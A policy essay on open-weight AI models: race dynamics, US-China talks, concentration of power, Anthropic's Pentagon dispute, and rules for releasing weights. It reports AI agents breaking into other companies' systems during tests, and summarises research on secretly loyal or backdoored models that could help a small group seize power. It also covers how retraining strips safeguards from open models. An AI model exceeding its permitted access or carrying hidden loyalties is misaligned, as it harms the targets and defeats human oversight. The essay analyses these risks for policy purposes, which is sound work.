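Suppose two teams with full enmity know each other's abilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could win by choosing just under 0.2. The rival would take that gamble because it prefers a nearly 20% chance of a safe victory to certain defeat. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to 0.3, because the rival would then have to give up safety entirely just to tie. That leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity is half as strong, the rival has less reason to gamble, and the leader can raise its safety to 0.6.

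The table gives the average risk of disaster over all the abilities that the teams might have.

| Number of teams | What the teams know | Full enmity | Half as much enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No abilities, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | Everyone's abilities | 67% | 42% |
| 5 | No abilities, not even their own | 80% | 60% |
| 5 | Everyone's abilities | 83% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make a race more dangerous because the leader tends to have a smaller lead. But if each team knows only its own ability and there is little hostility between teams, an extra team can slightly reduce the risk, because the winner is likely to be more able and can take more precautions and still win. Knowing everyone's abilities is more dangerous than knowing nothing, because teams that discover they are close cut back on safety to beat each other. Open release could worsen both problems, since it gives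 more teams a strong starting point and shows rivals how good a developer's model is.

These percentages illustrate how a race can work and aren't forecasts of a real one. In the model, the winner takes everything, the teams can't make agreements, and every safety measure slows a team down. In reality, some safety measures cause little delay. For example, OpenAI could probably have used its existing monitoring system before the attack on Hugging Face without slowing its work much.

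The model supports Amodei's wish for a bigger lead, since a leader that is twice as far ahead can take up to twice as many safety precautions. But halving the enmity between competitors has the same effect.

### How talk of a race can feed it

Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that several people in Washington who want a bigger lead over China gave no clear answer when asked how big it should be. Qian argues that people keep finding new reasons to think China is winning, although its models remain months behind. Some point to Chinese researchers going home, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Others point out that China generates about twice as much electricity as America, but most of it goes to industry, and AI companies can't use more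 power without the chips to run on it. If answering one worry only leads to another, no lead will ever seem large enough for Americans to accept a slowdown.

Talk of a race can also help to create one. Chinese officials who hear that America intends to win outright have a reason to hurry, and their hurry seems to confirm American fears. Something similar happened during the Cold War. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs soon showed that America was well ahead, but it still built about a thousand Minuteman missiles. Calmer speeches wouldn't end the competition over AI, however, because China's government has its own military and economic reasons to want better models, and Chinese companies compete with one another.

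China regulates AI too, in some ways more strictly than the United States. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required companies to pass a government security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public. The rules mostly concern political content, so they are a poor model for preventing catastrophes. Still, DeepSeek and Moonshot became strong competitors under them, which is evidence against the claim that any requirement before release would cripple American developers.

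Beijing may also become less willing to let companies give away their best models. Xi Jinping called for openness in a July speech, but he also called for AI to be secure and controllable, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* Webster thinks China hasn't yet decided how to balance the two. If it restricts its strongest open models, Americans can no longer argue that restricting American models is pointless because equally good Chinese models will be available anyway.

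### Talks between the United States and China

Trump has begun to discuss AI rules with China despite his warnings about regulation. In September 2026, he and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with its next exchange due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of what these would be, when they would take effect or how the two countries would apply them (KJZZ, 2026, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*).

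Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). This would be much broader than the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the new commitment did not appear in any written statement. Neither government could easily check whether the other was keeping to it.

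The incident channel would be more obviously useful if an American company's agents broke into a Chinese company during a test, the way OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face. Chinese officials might mistake the break-in for a government attack, and American officials could use the channel to explain what had happened before China retaliated.

Amodei thinks the two countries might also cooperate to keep AI from helping people make biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten both. The safety tests he wants before release would have to cover Chinese models too. Compliance would be easier to check for open models than for secret military systems, because each government could download the other country's models and test them. But it could do so only after their release, so an agreement to test models beforehand would still require some trust or access for inspectors.

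## Would this programme spread power or concentrate it?

Amodei fears that a government with the best AI could dominate every other country. A company or a president with the best AI might also dominate their own country, and accelerationists and their critics both say they want to prevent this. Andreessen expects competition and open models to keep AI out of any one company's control. Many of his critics expect the opposite, because building and running AI takes chips and data centres that few companies own.

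### What weakens the leading companies

Besides pushing down prices, open weights make it harder for a supplier to enforce bans on use. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to stop companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party from using Claude. Many Americans will approve of that decision, but a company that can do this could also cut off a newspaper or a political party. A developer of open weights can put a ban in its licence and sue people who break it, but it can't switch off their copies.

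Fast progress can also unseat a leader. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

Those figures are for models, though, and a company's new model can take the lead from its own earlier one. The table shows which models took the lead between August 2025 and June 2026, by Epoch AI's scores. Where a company released two versions on the same day, the table lists only the better one.

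| Released | Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.5 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.4 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.7 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.9 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.3 |

On these scores, OpenAI lost the lead once, to Google, and regained it after 23 days. Anthropic was twice only 0.3 points behind OpenAI, first when Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex, and again in June, when Claude Fable 5 trailed GPT-5.5 Pro. All of these gaps are much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so nobody can be sure who was really ahead. A customer could have chosen any of the three companies without losing much capability.

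Newcomers can catch up if they have enough money. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, raised billions of dollars and built one of the world's largest data centres. In 2025, xAI's Grok 4 had the same score as OpenAI's o3. DeepSeek and Moonshot, also founded in 2023, got close with far fewer chips, but every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI. Competition has stopped any one company from getting far ahead, but the lead has stayed within a small group of rich American companies.

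### What stays with a few companies

In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024), Widder, Whittaker and West examine the data, labour, software frameworks and computing power needed to build and use AI, as well as the models themselves. They accept that the most open systems let outsiders inspect, reuse and build on a model. But they conclude that openness alone doesn't disturb the concentration of power in AI, and that companies often use talk of openness to increase it.

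Computing power is the clearest example. Anyone may download Kimi K3, but few people own machines that can run it, so most users pay a cloud company. Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had a little over 60% of the world's cloud market in 2025. Those three companies and Meta spent about $400 billion on capital investment that year, much of it on data centres, and planned to spend far more in 2026. Nvidia sells most of the chips.

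Two organisations with the same weights can have very different amounts of power. A company that can run a million copies of a model at once can do more work in an hour than a laboratory running a hundred copies does in a year.

Data and distribution are also hard to share. Google keeps its search records and Meta keeps its users' posts, even if they publish models trained on that data. Microsoft can offer an AI assistant to the hundreds of millions of people who already use Office, while a startup with an equally good model has to find its own customers.

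Large companies can gain control even by giving software away. Widder and colleagues point out that such companies have co-opted many traditional open-source projects. Anyone can use the code for Google's Android, for example, but phone makers that wanted Google's app store had to agree not to sell phones running unapproved versions. The European Commission fined Google €4.3 billion in 2018, partly for this.

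The *Nature* article appeared two months before DeepSeek became famous, and its conclusion now looks too strong as a claim about models. By September 2026 open models were handling most of the tokens on OpenRouter, and many came from companies that hardly anyone had heard of in 2024. The conclusion still holds for computing power, because a customer who leaves OpenAI for Kimi K3 usually still pays a cloud company and, through it, Nvidia.

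### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site for open models. According to Nvidia's announcement, the price is $12.93 billion and more than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models. Estrada (2026) calculates that the price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue, so Nvidia is paying mostly for the company's position in open-source AI. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) describes the purchase as part of a push to control more of the software that AI developers depend on.

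Hugging Face had been fairly independent of any chipmaker. Fortune (2026) reported that it turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025. Hugging Face's investors included Nvidia's competitors AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026). Other companies that developers use to find or build open models are also being sold. Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion* lists a $6 billion deal between Nvidia and Poolside, which builds open-weight models, and the payment company Stripe's agreement to buy OpenRouter for $7.5 billion.

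Jensen Huang promises that Hugging Face will stay open to every model developer and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it. He also repeats the July letter's argument that open weights help distribute leadership in AI. Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep most of Huang's promise, because it would sell fewer chips if the site drove developers away. Nvidia also can't take back models that people have already downloaded.

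But it could favour itself in less obvious ways, such as by making models easier to run on its own chips than on AMD's, putting its own models at the top of search results, or studying which companies are trying which models. Microsoft's purchase of GitHub in 2018 is a mixed precedent. GitHub still hosts the code of Microsoft's competitors, but Microsoft and OpenAI also used public code from the site to build a commercial programming assistant, which angered many of the people who had written the code. Competition authorities can make promises like Huang's a binding condition of a purchase, but otherwise he or his successor can change them.

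### Who gets the gains

Even if thousands of companies shared the AI market, workers at the businesses that buy AI might not benefit much. In their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology raises ordinary people's pay only if it both makes employers want more workers, for example by creating new kinds of work, and those workers have enough bargaining power to get a share of the profits. They call groups that can stand up to owners and managers, such as trade unions, countervailing powers.

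Their main historical example is the Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Pay grew much faster later in the century, when railways and new industries needed more workers, unions had become legal and more men could vote. Those changes happened close together, so it is hard to tell how much of the wage growth came from bargaining power and how much from demand for labour.

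Andreessen could reply with Nordhaus's estimate that most of the value of an innovation goes to people other than the innovator. That is a fair reply about consumers, but a weaver who lost his trade to a machine was still worse off after the price of cloth fell. Similarly, open weights can give a small firm the same tools as a large one, but they don't give employees at either firm more say in how their employer uses them.

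If Acemoglu and Johnson are right, light regulation could leave workers with less protection when they most need it. But their argument doesn't support every new rule, because a rule that mainly protects large companies also weakens countervailing power.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Under Andreessen's plan, companies and governments would also work as partners, which would give each some power over the other. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the US government's classified networks. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" early in 2026, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

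Amodei gave his reasons on 26 February. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a detailed picture of every American's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary, but said that current models weren't reliable enough to control them. The Pentagon had threatened to stop using Claude, to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and to force it to remove the limits under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

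Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, carried out the threat to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that he used two laws, which let the government stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products. Anthropic had to challenge his use of them in two courts.

Anthropic won in California in August, when Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism (Fortune, 2026). Government lawyers had argued that AI models are so "enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't check them as it would check hardware (NPR, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). The ruling didn't oblige the Pentagon to keep buying Claude, which the Pentagon planned to stop using by the end of September (Outlook Business, *A US judge has blocked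 the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

Anthropic lost in Washington, where the appeals court upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises the majority's reasoning. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The judges found it reasonable to fear that a refusal during an operation could cost lives, and they decided this law, unlike the one in the California case, didn't require bad intent. The dissenting judge thought the law did require it.

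Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Seventeen former national security officials who had served under presidents of both parties supported Anthropic, writing that the ruling would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). They also noted that Hegseth announced his decision four days before he formally made it, and that the Pentagon remained interested in Anthropic's Mythos model.

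The government has a good argument that elected officials should decide how the armed forces fight. Amodei agrees that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but it could have bought from someone else without stopping its contractors from using Claude. It is also uncomfortable that a private company was setting limits on domestic surveillance that Congress had not set. Unlike Anthropic's contract, which could bind only its customers, a law against such surveillance would bind every supplier and every future president.

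If Anthropic had published Claude's weights, the Pentagon could have used the model for surveillance or weapons without asking. Releasing weights takes power from the developer and gives it to whoever can use the model on a large scale, often a government.

### Could a few people use AI to seize power?

In "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought explain how a small group might use AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. Someone who wants to seize power normally needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners tried to take control in Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer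 need people to cooperate.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three dangers. A head of state could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to them, and the loyalty might persist after the army or civil service adopted the model. And a few people could have sole access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

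The argument is based on reasoning about future systems, and it assumes AI that can replace most of a government's workforce, which doesn't exist yet. Still, it makes Anthropic's two limits, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, easier to understand. Mass surveillance would help a leader find opponents, and autonomous weapons would replace soldiers who might refuse to shoot those opponents.

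Open weights would help most against the risk of one group having sole access to advanced AI. If rivals, journalists and opposition parties can all use a model nearly as good as the leader's, the leader's advantage is smaller. But open models are months behind the best closed ones, and a plotter inside a company could use a new model before anyone outside knew it existed. The plotter would also have far more computing power than outsiders.

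Open-weight releases would help less against secret loyalties. Outsiders can study a published model, but they may not find a well-hidden back door, and a plotter has no reason to publish the model used for the coup. Releasing weights could increase the danger from models that are openly loyal to one leader. A dictator without an AI industry could download a capable model, train it to obey him and use it to watch his opponents, and no developer could cut him off.

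Faster development would probably increase the danger. A six-month lead is worth more when models improve faster. If AI progress becomes 1.9 times as fast, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic's models, a six-month lead equals more than 11 months at the old pace. Legislatures and courts would also have less time to decide who may command an army of machines. An accelerationist can answer that close competition between several companies is the best protection against a coup by any of them. That is a good argument against handing all advanced AI to one company or government project, but several companies can compete just as closely at a slower pace.

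Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, outside experts to look for secret loyalties, and several independent groups to have access to the most powerful capabilities. The Washington ruling makes the refusal training harder to achieve. A model that refuses only illegal orders would still be available for "all lawful purposes", but the judges counted Claude's past refusals as evidence of risk, so a company that wants military contracts now has a reason to build models that never refuse.

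### Fewer holders or no control

Restricting access to a dangerous AI capability leaves it with fewer people, but nobody can control it once it is released. Anthropic alone chose who could use its Mythos Preview model, and a hospital that wasn't chosen had no right of appeal. If Anthropic had published the weights, the hospital could have used the model, but so could any criminal with enough computing power.

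Whether it is worse to spread power or concentrate it depends on the capability. If many people could start a pandemic, one of them could cause a disaster even if all the others were responsible. If each of them independently had a 1-in-1,000 chance of misusing the capability in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year would be about 1% with 10 people and almost 100% with 10,000.

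Other capabilities are dangerous mainly when one group has them and its opponents don't, so wider access makes them safer. If only one political party had an AI that could plan brilliant campaigns, that party could win election after election. It would lose much of that advantage if the other parties had the same AI.

Powerful hacking models are dangerous both when many people have them and when only one group does. A criminal needs to find only one badly defended hospital, so each additional person with such a model adds some risk. But if only one government or company had such a model, it could read its opponents' messages and disable their computers, and they would have no comparable tool for finding the flaws it was using.

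## What lies between banning open weights and leaving them alone?

Few people in the American debate want a total ban on open weights. In Anthropic's statement of 27 July 2026, Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". The signatories of the July letter published by Microsoft (2026) asked lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions", a phrase that leaves room for later ones. White House officials say they want both open and closed models to succeed, according to CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026). Some officials have considered barring Chinese models, but most of the debate is about what developers should have to do before publishing weights and which developers a rule would cover.

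### Exempting open models

On 4 August the White House showed companies its framework for voluntary testing, and journalists then disagreed about which open models it exempted. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described the exempt models as American, and so did Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). Bloomberg's sources, quoted in The Straits Times, said that Chinese models were exempt too. The definition in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) covers only closed-source models, so every open model is exempt, whoever made it. The White House hasn't published the text, so all of these reports depend on unnamed people who attended the briefings. Xinhua also reported that open models could face review later if their abilities increase sharply.

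The exemption requires nothing of open developers, so it prevents no misuse, but it spares them delay and expense. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* makes the best case for it. It argues that because the break-ins of 2026 happened at companies that controlled their models, safeguards and computers, those companies should improve their containment, and the government needn't become a "national software-release office". That is a reasonable conclusion about the break-ins, but it overlooks that a closed developer can still fix a fault for everyone after release, while an open one can't.

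Meta's case shows how odd the exemption for open-weight models can look. Its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got into another company's systems during a test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of a newer version. A commentator in Tech Policy Press objected that a plan to publish the weights is no reason to skip the tests. The exemption changes few decisions while testing is voluntary. If testing became compulsory and the exemption stayed, a company that expected a bad result could avoid the test by publishing the model's weights.

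The EU's AI Act has a narrower exemption. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights and architecture under a free licence doesn't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

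That threshold can miss capable models. A common estimate of training operations multiplies six by the number of weights the model uses for each token and by the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek-V3 was one of the best open models of its day. It uses 37 billion weights per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but only after somebody has noticed that it is dangerous.

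### Testing every sufficiently capable model

Amodei wants compulsory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Weaker models from startups and universities would be exempt. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, had already advised the government in 2024 to set criteria for which models need testing before their developers make the weights widely available.

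Casper and colleagues want evaluators to alter an open model as an attacker might and then test it, because the published version may look much safer than the altered one. Tse and colleagues, who include employees of the Chinese open developer Z.ai, accept that risk limits should be stricter for open models than for closed ones with the same abilities, because an open developer can't step in after release if the tests missed something. They would apply their framework only to open models near the frontier, and say that nobody has yet worked out specific risk limits for open weights.

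A law would also have to state what happens when a model does badly in an evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal for compulsory evaluation by CAISI, the US government's testing centre. Under the proposal, CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI had too few staff to meet its deadlines, developers could therefore release models that no one had judged safe.

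Testing the biggest companies' models looks manageable. OpenAI released six models that took the lead on Epoch AI's index between August 2025 and April 2026, a rate of about eight a year. If five developers kept up that pace and each evaluation took 30 days, CAISI would have three or four evaluations in progress at any time. Open developers would add to that number, and their models would take longer to test because evaluators would have to alter them first.

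Third Way, a centrist think tank, wants independent evaluators to determine whether a model is safe to release before it launches. This is a sensible question to ask, but tests can't prove that a model is safe, so a law requiring proof would ban the release of any capable model. Lawmakers would have to decide how much doubt to accept and whether the developer or the government must produce the evidence.

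### Releasing weights after a delay

A developer could also keep the weights private at first, let selected people use the model through a hosted service, and publish them once defenders had prepared. Casper and colleagues point out that this period lets the developer see unexpected uses and change its safeguards or plans. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, an American company that releases open models, combines staged release with safety tests and support for defenders. *Beyond the Binary* and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* propose tiers, with stricter conditions for more capable models.

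A delay is most useful against hacking, as Mozilla's repairs to Firefox showed, but somebody has to decide when defenders are ready. As far as Anthropic knew, open-source projects fixed the flaws it had reported to them at an average rate of about three a day between May and November 2026. At that rate, fixing the remaining 4,458 would take almost four years, even if nobody reported another, so waiting for every repair would amount to a ban. A fixed delay of about six months, with money for maintainers and priority for the most widely used software, would be more practical.

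The delay also makes users wait longer for the model, and a small developer may run short of money in that time. The delay fails completely if someone steals the weights or a competitor publishes an equally capable model before it ends.

### Can developers make open models safer?

These conditions would be easier to meet if developers could publish useful models that lack the most dangerous abilities. The most promising method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, because it is hard to extract knowledge from a model that never learned it.

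In "Deep Ignorance" (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, removing documents relevant to biological weapons from the training data for some of them. The models trained on filtered data did much worse than the others on questions about biological threats and about as well on unrelated subjects. They also largely resisted retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, though it also removed many harmless documents.

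The method has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them in a prompt. They were also tiny by current standards, since Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights. Nobody knows whether larger models need more thorough filtering or can work out the missing knowledge from harmless sources. Results also depend on how a developer filters the data, and Casper and colleagues report that one attempt on OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective.

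Filtering seems to work best when developers remove a whole field of science. It works less well for attitudes, such as willingness to refuse harmful requests. It may also be a poor way to prevent hacking, because the knowledge needed to fix a software flaw also helps people exploit it. A model that had learned nothing about such flaws would be of little use to defenders.

Other researchers try to train models whose safeguards survive later modification. In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported a method that withstood thousands of steps of retraining, but Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found later that year that such results depended heavily on how researchers ran the test. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them expensive. The expense is a limited deterrent, because once one person pays it and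 publishes the altered copy, everyone else can download it.

Amodei mentions a newer approach, modular training, which Anthropic has worked on with the company AE Studio. It steers what a model learns about a dangerous subject into one part of the network. The developer can then delete that part before publishing the weights and keep the complete version for vetted customers. "Beyond Data Filtering" (Igor Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method on biology. Restoring the deleted knowledge took seven times as much retraining as it did with an earlier method for removing knowledge from models. The model had only 254 million weights, so it is too early to base a law on this result. If the method works on large models, vaccine researchers could still use a version with the knowledge of viruses that filtering would have left out.

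### What governments could offer in return

Developers may accept conditions more readily if they get something in return. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026 by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes such an exchange. Leading AI companies want protection from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. Under the proposal, companies that used this protection would have to publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations.

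The companies' legal worries seem genuine. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often blame their lawyers' fear of antitrust suits for the lack of cooperation on security. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission added to the uncertainty in late 2024 by withdrawing their guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

The exchange would give the public both open models and independent evaluation without forcing any company to take part. Its main weakness is that participation is voluntary, so a company could refuse if it valued secrecy more than legal protection. A company that accepted might publish models just good enough to count as "capable", or press evaluators to approve a risky model before a deadline. To reduce that pressure, the schedule should allow a company to publish a weaker model when its intended one fails evaluation. Regulators would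 also have to make sure that rivals discussing stolen model outputs didn't start discussing prices.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act offers support with fewer conditions. Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced it on 27 August 2026 as H.R. 10152, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026). It would direct the Commerce Department to help American open models by finding and removing barriers to their use. The department would also publish assessments of models from countries such as China, covering privacy, censorship, safeguards, and chemical and biological threats. It would then compare foreign and American models on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance, according to his office's *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026).

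Safety isn't in that list of comparisons, so the bill could help a risky American model as much as a safe one. A House subcommittee approved it on 1 September and sent it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee. Like any other bill, it will lapse in early January if it hasn't passed, and Evans can't reintroduce it because Manny Rutinel won his seat in November. The House has been slow with other AI bills too. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 approved by the Science Committee had reached the floor.

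Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes a more useful way to spend public money. The government would promise to pay American developers for open models that met set standards of performance and safety, and would pay only on delivery. Unlike the Evans bill, this would reward safety directly. Hedlin thinks it would cost tens of billions of dollars, which is a lot to spend before people agree on how to measure an open model's safety.

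### One model under each rule

Suppose an American company has trained a model that it wants to release openly. The model attacks browsers better than any existing open model, and as well as the best closed models did five months ago. It also answers written questions about viruses as well as experts do, but nobody knows whether it would help a novice in a laboratory. The table shows what would probably happen under each option.

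| Rule | Release | Hacking risk | Biological risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption | Immediate | Defenders get no warning | Unknown |
| EU AI Act, if the model counts as a systemic risk | When the company has assessed and reduced the risks; no permit needed | Depends on the company's precautions | Depends on how the company treats doubt |
| Compulsory tests, no power to block | After the deadline | Defenders get a few weeks' warning | Probably still unknown |
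| Compulsory tests, power to block | Depends on who must produce the evidence | Low if blocked | Low if blocked |
| Six-month delay | Six months late | Lower for software that updates quickly | Unchanged, but there is time for a better study |
| Antitrust exchange | When it passes evaluation, if the company accepted the deal | Depends on the pass mark | Depends on the pass mark |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Immediate, with government promotion | Defenders get no warning | Unknown |
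| Biology filtered from the training data | Immediate | Unchanged | Lower, by an uncertain amount |

No single rule deals well with both risks. The best result comes from filtering dangerous biology out of the training data, testing an altered copy of the model, and delaying release for six months while software companies repair their products. Researchers could use the same six months for a trial with novices, since the laboratory work in the 2025 trial took less than three months. If the novices gained nothing important, the developer would publish the model. Otherwise it would have to remove more of the dangerous knowledge or keep the weights private.

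This combination makes the public wait six months and makes the model worse at some legitimate biology. It also requires the company to filter the data before training, because filtering it after an evaluator finds dangerous knowledge in the finished model means training the model again. A law that requires testing only just before release would therefore come too late to encourage filtering, the most promising safeguard.

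### Developers in other countries

The hardest objection to these conditions is that a Chinese company can ignore them. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that foreign open models will remain available whatever rules America adopts. Suppose a Chinese developer publishes an equally good hacking model two months into the six-month delay. Criminals can then use the Chinese model, and withholding the American one for the remaining four months mostly deprives defenders of a choice.

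This is a good reason to end a delay early when a comparable model is already public, but it doesn't justify having no rule. The American model in the example was ahead of every open competitor, so the delay protected people for two months. A foreign model that matches it at hacking may not match it in biology, so the biological conditions should stay until one does. The regulator also shouldn't relax the rules for every small foreign advance, because the total risk would still grow.

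American law can reach businesses that use foreign models, even if it can't reach the models' developers. In 2025 the Trump administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). This rule would affect many ordinary users but do much less to stop a criminal who runs a model on computers rented abroad. The EU's rules formally cover any developer that offers a model in the EU, but European officials can't recall copies that people have already downloaded either.

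Governments can also act before foreign weights exist. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are the obvious one, since a developer needs far more of them to train a frontier model than a criminal needs to run it. Limits on chips would slow foreign developers but wouldn't make the models they release any safer.

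Defences such as screening DNA orders, which the Wilson Center also mentions, protect people equally well whether an attacker uses a Chinese model or an American one. They also don't require a court to decide which model the attacker used.

Binding Chinese developers would take an agreement with China, as Amodei accepts. Z.ai helped write a framework with stricter limits for open models, which suggests that Chinese companies might accept some common standards. But a written framework isn't enough, since the safeguards on Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 failed most of Anthropic's tests.

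Hedlin thinks America would bargain better if it had strong open models of its own, because both countries would then be limiting something they wanted to release. Otherwise China might see American safety proposals as an attempt to cripple its industry. *GT Voice*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, has already accused the Evans bill of "blatant double standards".

A first agreement could cover only the delay between offering a model as a service and publishing its weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through its own service for 11 days before publishing the weights, and the British and American institutes reported their hacking tests four days before the weights came out. If each country promised a delay of a few months for its most capable models, the other's evaluators could test them for biological dangers while the developer could still withhold the weights.
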